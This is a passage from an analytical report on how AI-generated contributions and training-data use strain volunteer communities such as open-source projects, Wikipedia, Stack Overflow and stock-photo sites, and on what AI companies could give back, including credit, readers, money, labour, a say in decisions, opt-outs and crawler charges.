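Some projects went further and changed how people can contribute. tldraw, a toolkit for drawing on web pages, stopped accepting pull requests from outsiders and said the change was temporary, until GitHub provided better tools for managing them. The programming language project Zig moved from GitHub to Codeberg, a smaller host, where it expected fewer violations of its ban on AI because GitHub promotes its AI features heavily.

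Other maintainers want help from AI. Contributors to Immich, a program for storing photographs, argued that "continuously rejecting LLM-generated code is not a good approach". CloudNativePG, which runs databases on clusters of computers, says it wants to make a person answer for every contribution, without banning AI.

### Burnout, closed doors or neither

Overload could drive maintainers out, but none of these studies tracked whether they left. Xu and colleagues measured core developers' activity, not how they felt about it, and Yang and colleagues read rules and discussions. The strongest complaints come from people who were still working on their projects at the time. To detect burnout, researchers would need to record how many submissions each maintainer received, then compare how long maintainers stayed in projects with a sudden increase and in similar projects without one.

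There is some reason to expect maintainers to quit over the work of reviewing AI-generated code. In the surveys of programmers, enjoyment and learning were among the main reasons for contributing, and reviewing a stranger's generated code offers less of both than writing one's own. Maintainers who quit because the work got worse may also resent the AI companies, whose products caused the extra work, but credit or a fee for training data would not reduce that work.

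Restrictions on outside contributions are easier to document, and so far they are usually partial. curl stopped paying for reports but still accepts them. Forty of the 67 projects allow AI-assisted work under certain conditions, and tldraw, which refuses all outside code, is an extreme case. Many projects may have become slower to answer strangers without writing a rule, which would not appear in a study of written policies.

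Closing a project to outside contributors protects its current maintainers but makes it harder to recruit new ones. If a project has ten maintainers, loses a tenth of them each year and normally replaces them from among its outside contributors, closing to outsiders would leave it with about six after five years. A project that stays open without protecting its reviewers could lose maintainers sooner. AI tools that check submissions or write code might let a smaller group do the same work, so the program need not get worse, but fewer people would understand it.

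## What can be given back, and whether it keeps contributors

AI companies could give communities credit, readers, money, labour or a say in decisions. Which of these keeps people contributing depends on why they contribute. For example, a payment to the Wikimedia Foundation does little for an editor who wants thanks, and a maintainer who wants fewer careless pull requests needs more than thanks.

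| Return | Whom it should satisfy | Who has tried it | Evidence on what contributors did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit and thanks | People who want esteem | Contributors, towards each other | Randomised experiments, most of them positive |
| Readers | People who write for an audience | Search engines, through links | Indirect, from China's block on Wikipedia |
| Money for the host | People who care what the community gets back | Customers of Wikimedia, Stack Overflow and Reddit | Protests, but no measured effect |
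| Money for the contributor | People who want income | Shutterstock, Unsplash+ | Experiments with other kinds of payment |
| Labour | Overworked maintainers | Companies that lend engineers or tools | None |
| A say in decisions | People who expect the host to consult them | Wikimedia, Stack Overflow | Individual cases |

In none of the experiments did the thanks or money come from an AI company.

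### Awards and upvotes

Gallus (2016), in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, tested a purely symbolic badge, the Edelweiss, on the German-language Wikipedia, where many newcomers soon stopped editing. According to WAPPP Wire (2015), a Harvard research programme's blog, the study included 4,007 new editors. Gallus screened out vandals and corporate accounts, then chose the winners at random. Winners got the badge on their profile pages, an explanation of the honour and a place on a public list.

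Scientific American's *What Makes Wikipedia's Volunteer Editors Volunteer?* reports that a month after the award, the share of winners still editing was 20% higher than the share of other newcomers. For every 100 who would have stayed without a badge, about 120 stayed with one. The gap was 14% after two months and appeared among both occasional and busy editors. An earlier version of the study, Gallus's *Fostering Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good*, reports that the effect lasted for the four quarters after the award.

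Wachs and colleagues tested a much smaller gesture, an anonymous upvote on Stack Overflow. From June to October 2022, a script upvoted about 80 randomly chosen new questions a day and left another 200 alone for comparison. Half of the 80 got a second upvote about two hours later. The final sample had 22,856 users, who did not know they were in an experiment.

| Within four weeks, the user | Without an added upvote | With one or two |
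|---|---|---|
| Asked another question | 27.1% | 28.8% |
| Answered someone else's question | 16.3% | 18.4% |

For about every 48 questions the researchers upvoted, one more person answered somebody else's question. A second upvote made no further difference. After twelve weeks the effect on asking had faded, but the effect on answering had not.

The upvote also pushed the question up the site's rankings, so more people saw it and someone was more likely to answer. Wachs and colleagues estimate that this explains a substantial part of the rise in answering, while the rise in asking came mostly from the upvote itself. People who got help seem to have become more willing to help strangers, which is generalized reciprocity. If so, a site with few people left to answer also loses some of its future helpers.

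Users in the comparison group dropped out of the data more often, mainly because they had deleted their questions, but the effects held after a worst-case correction for this. The median asker had only 15 reputation points, so the ten from one upvote raised their total by two-thirds and brought them closer to privileges such as commenting. Users may have valued the points for that reason, so gratitude may explain only part of the result.

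Wachs and colleagues also describe earlier experiments. Awards from fellow editors raised Wikipedia contributors' output by 60%, and the effect lasted more than 90 days. In a 2025 experiment on Stack Overflow, upvotes on answers led their authors to write 15% more answers but not to ask more questions. On Reddit, users who received a paid award posted more, and their new posts resembled the awarded post.

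Recognition worked less well for recruiting outsiders. In *Motivating Experts to Contribute to Digital Public Goods*, Chen, Farzan and colleagues invited academic experts to help with Wikipedia articles and varied what the invitation stressed, including the recognition the experts would get. When the invitation said that an article matched their expertise, 51% expressed interest, compared with 45% otherwise. None of the versions had a significant effect on what the experts then contributed. Unlike the people Gallus thanked, these experts had not yet done anything when they were promised recognition.

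Upvotes and badges can't make up for the loss of people who now ask chatbots instead. If each of the 969 questions asked on Stack Overflow in September 2026 had received an upvote and the number of questions had risen by 6%, the site would have gained about 60 questions. Thanking contributors could do more on Wikipedia, which is short of newcomers who stay.

### Naming sources in AI answers

A credit line in a chatbot's answer is a weaker form of thanks than a badge, because it usually names Wikipedia rather than the editor and doesn't show the editor that anyone judged the work to be good. A chatbot could name the person on Stack Overflow and Unsplash, where each contribution has one main author.

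How hard it is to credit sources depends on where the answer comes from. A system that retrieves web pages to write its answer can list those pages, although it may list some that made no difference to the answer. A model answering from its training has no such list, because training adjusts billions of numbers slightly for each text, and the finished model keeps no record of which fact came from which text.

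Researchers can try to trace a model's output back to a given text by asking how the model would have behaved without it. Suppose two articles give the date of a battle, and the model gets the date right if it has seen either one. Removing either article alone changes nothing, so this test gives neither author credit. Data Shapley solves this problem by adding the articles in every possible order and averaging what each one contributes. Whichever article is added first supplies the date, and each comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets half the credit.

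The exact calculation needs a result for every combination of sources. Two sources have four combinations, 20 have over a million, and in principle each combination requires training a model again. Chaimanowong (2026) notes in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* that in practice this limits the method to sharing revenue among a few large data suppliers. Influence functions, which estimate how the model would change if one text counted slightly more, need less computation. They still need a lot for large models, and researchers dispute whether the results are meaningful for models of that size. Both methods also require someone to choose what counts as a better model, and that choice affects each author's share.

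The Wikimedia Foundation made a similar legal distinction in a brief that it asked a federal judge in New York, on 29 October 2026, for permission to file in the copyright cases against OpenAI and Microsoft. As Rijo (2026) explains in *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*, the foundation argues that training was probably fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent, but that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. If courts agreed, a chatbot that reproduces Wikipedia's text in this way would have to give credit and keep the text under the same open licence. By early November the judge had not decided whether to accept the brief.

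So the Foundation is demanding credit where companies can give it and has mostly conceded training, the use that many contributors resent. It had its own reasons for conceding this. Wright (2026) reports in *Wikimedia Foundation Tries to Save Itself From Oblivion* that the brief mentions ways language models help Wikimedia, such as finding personal information that people have posted illegally. Wright also thinks a blanket victory for the AI companies could end the kind of licensed publishing that Wikipedia depends on.

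### Readers

Credit brings readers only if people click through to the source. Under a deal The Atlantic made with OpenAI in May 2024, ChatGPT is supposed to link to the magazine when it cites an article, but someone who already has the answer has little reason to follow the link.

Communities can also win readers back without help from AI companies. *Election cycles come and go, and Wikimedia Foundation achieves record revenue* (Oltrepier, Bri and Kolbe, 2025) describes how two volunteers used the Community Wishlist, where editors request technical changes, to report problems with how Google handled Wikimedia Commons. Engineers found that Google knew of only half of the library's 140 million pages and had dropped 20 million of those because of how the site redirected mobile phones. They turned the redirect off for Google's crawler in June 2025, and visits from Google doubled over the next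 eleven weeks. The Foundation did not report whether people uploaded more pictures as a result.

### Money for the host

Companies can copy Wikipedia for free, so Wikimedia Enterprise sells them a faster and more reliable service. Customers can request the latest version of a single article, download an hourly updated file of any language edition, or receive changes as editors make them. In January 2026, Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners for the first time, alongside Google and several smaller firms. It did not list OpenAI or Anthropic. The Wikimedia Foundation has not disclosed what the partners pay, according to BestMediaInfo's *Wikimedia expands AI data deals with Amazon, Google, Meta and others*.

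| Year to June | Enterprise revenue |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $3.2 million |
| 2024 | $3.4 million |
| 2025 | $8.3 million |

The first two figures come from The Signpost (2024) and the last from the Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Enterprise financial report fiscal year 2024–2025*. Enterprise cost $4.4 million to run in 2024–25, its first full year of profit, and has earned back what the Foundation invested in it. But it supplied only 4% of the Foundation's revenue. If donations fell 8%, as readership has, the Foundation would probably lose more than Enterprise brings in. That had not happened by June 2025, when the Foundation finished a year of record revenue.

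AFP's *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says* (2026) reports that Jimmy Wales wants AI companies to "pay their fair share" because their requests cost the Foundation money. His argument is about server costs, but editors supply the articles, and a company that pays for bandwidth has not necessarily repaid them.

Reddit and Stack Overflow sell access to what their users wrote. Reddit licensed its posts to Google in early 2024, reportedly for about $60 million a year, and made a deal with OpenAI that May. Both are companies, and the volunteers who moderate their forums receive none of the money. Such sales can make contributors' grievances worse because they put a price on work that people had thought of as a gift. Stack Overflow's users disliked its deals with OpenAI and Google more than its other AI announcements.

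Wikimedia's deals should offend fewer people because the Foundation is a nonprofit, its paying customers get no extra rights, and the money supports the encyclopedia the editors work on. An editor could still object that the Foundation now has a financial interest in pleasing AI companies. Researchers have not measured whether Wikimedia Enterprise has changed how much people edit.

Giving money to the host also does little for people who think it already has enough. In December 2026 the Foundation asked British readers to donate, saying that rising hardware costs were making Wikipedia more expensive to run. *Wikipedia's UK Donation Plea Sparks Viral Backlash Over Its $328M Reserves* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that social media users responded by pointing to the Foundation's assets. These critics were readers and potential donors, but editors read the same figures. An editor who believes the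 Foundation is rich is unlikely to feel repaid by Amazon's payments to it.

### Money for the contributor

Paying Wikipedia's editors directly would give each of them very little. If the Foundation had divided Enterprise's $3.9 million surplus equally among 600,000 active account holders, each would have received about $6.50 for the year. Payments this small are the most likely to cause motivation crowding, since an editor who gets $6.50 can see how little the company values the work.

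Stock-photo sites have more experience paying contributors. Shutterstock licenses its contributors' pictures to AI developers and shares part of the income through a contributor fund, in proportion to how many pictures each person supplied. Unsplash+ pays photographers for pictures that subscribers may download but not use to train AI, so it offers both income and a way to keep pictures out of training. Photographers whose work Unsplash had released for training were especially likely to join, but that doesn't show whether payment would have kept them uploading free pictures.

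Payment can change what a site does as well as what contributors do. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a site that sells pictures by two creators, one better than the other, along with pictures from its own AI. Each creator's pictures suit some customers' tastes better than others, while the AI can match anyone's taste exactly if it has trained on both creators' work. The site sets one price for the creators' pictures and another for the AI's. A creator who can't cover their costs leaves and takes their pictures out of the training data.

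The table applies the model's formulas to an example with 1,000 customers. A customer values a picture that exactly matches their taste at 60 cents if the weaker creator made it and 80 cents if the stronger one did. The creators get 60% of the sales of their own pictures. Their costs are $30 and $40, and the AI is worthless without their work. In the last column, the creators also split 60% of the AI's revenue equally.

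| | Before AI | AI, no pay for training | AI, with pay for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a creator's picture | $0.35 | $0.50 | $0.75 |
| Price of an AI picture | – | $0.70 | $0.70 |
| Customers of the weaker creator | 250 | 100 | 0 |
| Customers of the stronger creator | 450 | 300 | 50 |
| Customers of the AI | – | 600 | 950 |
| Weaker creator's income | $53 | $30 | $200 |
| Stronger creator's income | $95 | $90 | $222 |
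| Site's profit | $98 | $500 | $281 |
| Customers' total gain | $133 | $50 | $1 |

If the site doesn't pay creators for training, it has to keep the weaker creator's sales high enough to cover her $30 costs, or it loses her pictures and its AI gets worse. It therefore holds the price of creators' work down to 50 cents. If it does pay, her share of the AI's revenue covers her costs even if she sells nothing, so the site can raise the price until nobody buys from her. The AI's quality and price are the same in both cases, so the payment alone moves 350 customers from the creators to the AI.

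Both creators earn more this way, and Luo and colleagues find that total gains across everyone also rise. Customers and the site lose, and in this example the site would pay creators only if the law required it. If customers have to work hard to get what they want from the AI, some go back to the creators. Sharing the money by quality shifts income to the stronger creator and may fail to keep a weaker one whose pictures add little to the AI.

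The result depends on creators being able to withdraw their work. Volunteers can't, so the threat of withdrawal that protects sales in the middle column does not protect an editor's readership. The model also includes only money, and a photographer who gives pictures away for recognition would be worse off with $200 and no viewers.

A search company that depends on Wikipedia has a reason to keep sending people there, because some of them become the editors and donors who keep it going. If the company pays the Wikimedia Foundation directly, it has less reason to care about those visits. Wikipedia could then lose readers, and the Foundation can't use the money to replace the editors some of them would have become.

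Funds that pay by volume have a simpler problem, which is that contributors can increase their share by uploading generated pictures. Suppose a fund divides $1,000 among 100 photographers who have each supplied ten pictures, so each gets $10. If one of them uploads 1,000 generated pictures instead, that person gets about $503 and the others about $5 each. Chaimanowong warns that a site which can't recognise AI pictures may encourage this, and that future models would then train on the output of earlier ones.

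His own model gives a more hopeful result. Creators can make a work by hand at some cost, publish whatever an AI produces at no cost, or do nothing, and a work earns less when many others serve the same taste. Without intervention, most creators use AI, which leaves too many works for some tastes and too few for others. When the site pays a bonus for work that is in short supply, more people make works by hand, and the site's profit rises even though it can't tell who used AI. The bonus works because AI users in the model can't choose what they get. People using image generators in 2026 can describe the picture they want, so they could aim for the bonus too.

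### Labour

A company can also lend engineers to a project or give it tools. This is the most direct way to reduce overwork, but only if the help covers the work volunteers find hardest. A company that reports a flaw should therefore also supply a tested fix. Employers usually choose what their engineers work on, so unglamorous jobs like reviewing newcomers' code may still fall to volunteers.

It is not yet known whether donated labour keeps volunteers contributing. It could relieve people who are close to quitting, but it could also convince others that the project no longer needs them, as happened with Mozilla's Japanese translators when a bot took over their pages.

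### Opt-outs, signals and charges

Contributors and hosts can also set rules that oblige companies to give something back or to stay away. The simplest is an opt-out. In December 2022 Stability AI agreed to exclude pictures from Stable Diffusion 3's training data if artists withdrew them through Spawning, a startup. By the deadline in March 2023, artists and sites had withdrawn 80 million pictures, according to The Decoder's *Artists remove 80 million images from Stable Diffusion 3 training data*. Artists sent only about 40,000 requests through Spawning's own search page. Most of the rest came through partner sites such as ArtStation and Shutterstock, some of which excluded pictures by default.

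The 80 million opted-out pictures were about 3% of the dataset. If the error rate falls by 5% with each doubling of the data, as in the example of a data strike, losing 3% of the data raises it by about 0.2%. Opting out therefore gives artists almost no power over the company, though it does give them control over their own pictures. It may stop a model from imitating a particular artist, although users can add that artist's pictures themselves. Some artists objected to having to register with a website to remove their work from a dataset they had never agreed to be in.

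Website owners have a blunter tool in robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should leave alone. Shayne Longpre and colleagues estimated in 2024 that within a year owners had closed to crawlers about 28% of the most important and actively maintained sources in C4, a widely used training collection. But crawlers can ignore the file, so a site that wants to enforce it has to identify and block them.

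Newer proposals let owners ask for something in return. In June 2025, Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia's licence, proposed CC signals. Whoever looks after a collection would attach a machine-readable statement that AI developers may use it on one of several conditions: that they give credit, support the collection with money or other help, support the wider pool of open work, or keep the resulting AI system open. Supporting the collection is direct reciprocity, and supporting the wider pool is generalized reciprocity.

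Where the law requires no permission, the signals would rely on norms. A developer that ignored a signal would face no sanction, and one that complied would give an advantage to competitors that didn't. The law may be moving toward requiring no permission for AI training. The US government has told the court in the OpenAI cases that training should count as fair use, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*.

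Charging crawlers for access doesn't depend on goodwill. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, began testing a system that lets a site refuse a crawler's request until the crawler's owner pays. That September, a group of publishers and technology firms, including Reddit, backed Really Simple Licensing, a standard format for such terms. A charge also gives crawlers' owners a reason to stop fetching the same page repeatedly, which would help volunteers who run their own servers even if nobody paid.

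The main objection to restricting access is that it hurts students, small companies and volunteers more than the large AI companies. If a site the size of Wikipedia charged a tenth of a cent per article, copying all 66 million would cost $66,000, which is trivial for OpenAI but more than most doctoral students have. Large companies also hold copies from before the restrictions, so new rules can protect them from smaller rivals. When Reddit began charging for heavy access in 2023, partly to stop AI companies from taking its posts for free, the makers of independent apps could not afford it. Volunteer moderators who used those apps closed thousands of forums in protest. Stack Exchange's moderators also fought to restore the free data dump.

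Supporters of charges can reply that an open site also needs somebody to pay for its servers, and that it can charge by use rather than identity. Wikimedia already does this by keeping its text free to download and charging companies for faster access. This protects researchers, readers and the right to leave with a copy, but it raises much less money than Reddit's approach. A company that accepts slower data can also still pay nothing, so the arrangement can't satisfy volunteers who object to companies using their work for free.

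### A say in decisions

Giving contributors a say in decisions costs a company little, and many have complained of not having one. When volunteers have had a say, it has sometimes changed decisions. BestMediaInfo notes that the Wikimedia Foundation halted a trial of AI-written article summaries after editors objected. A request from two volunteers led to the repair that doubled visits to Commons from Google. After the 2023 strike, Stack Overflow's moderators regained the power to remove machine-written posts.

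Consultation doesn't always give contributors what they want. In 2025 the Foundation consulted the public on Wikinews, its volunteer news site, which had just over 700 active editors in 31 languages. The task force that ran the consultation then recommended closing the site and archiving its articles. Editors also elect some of the Foundation's trustees, but that year the board removed two candidates before voting began, a decision many editors criticised. Two other candidates won seats, and Oltrepier and colleagues say the election otherwise went to plan.

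These votes and consultations concern the host. No AI company gives Wikipedia's editors a vote on how it uses their articles. Editors who want one would first have to agree among themselves, since some would forbid AI training and others, like HaeB, would defend it.

Nobody has compared how long contributors stay at sites that consult them and at similar sites that don't. Consulting contributors after they have protested may also be too late, since long after Lofter withdrew its image tool, its artists were still posting less.
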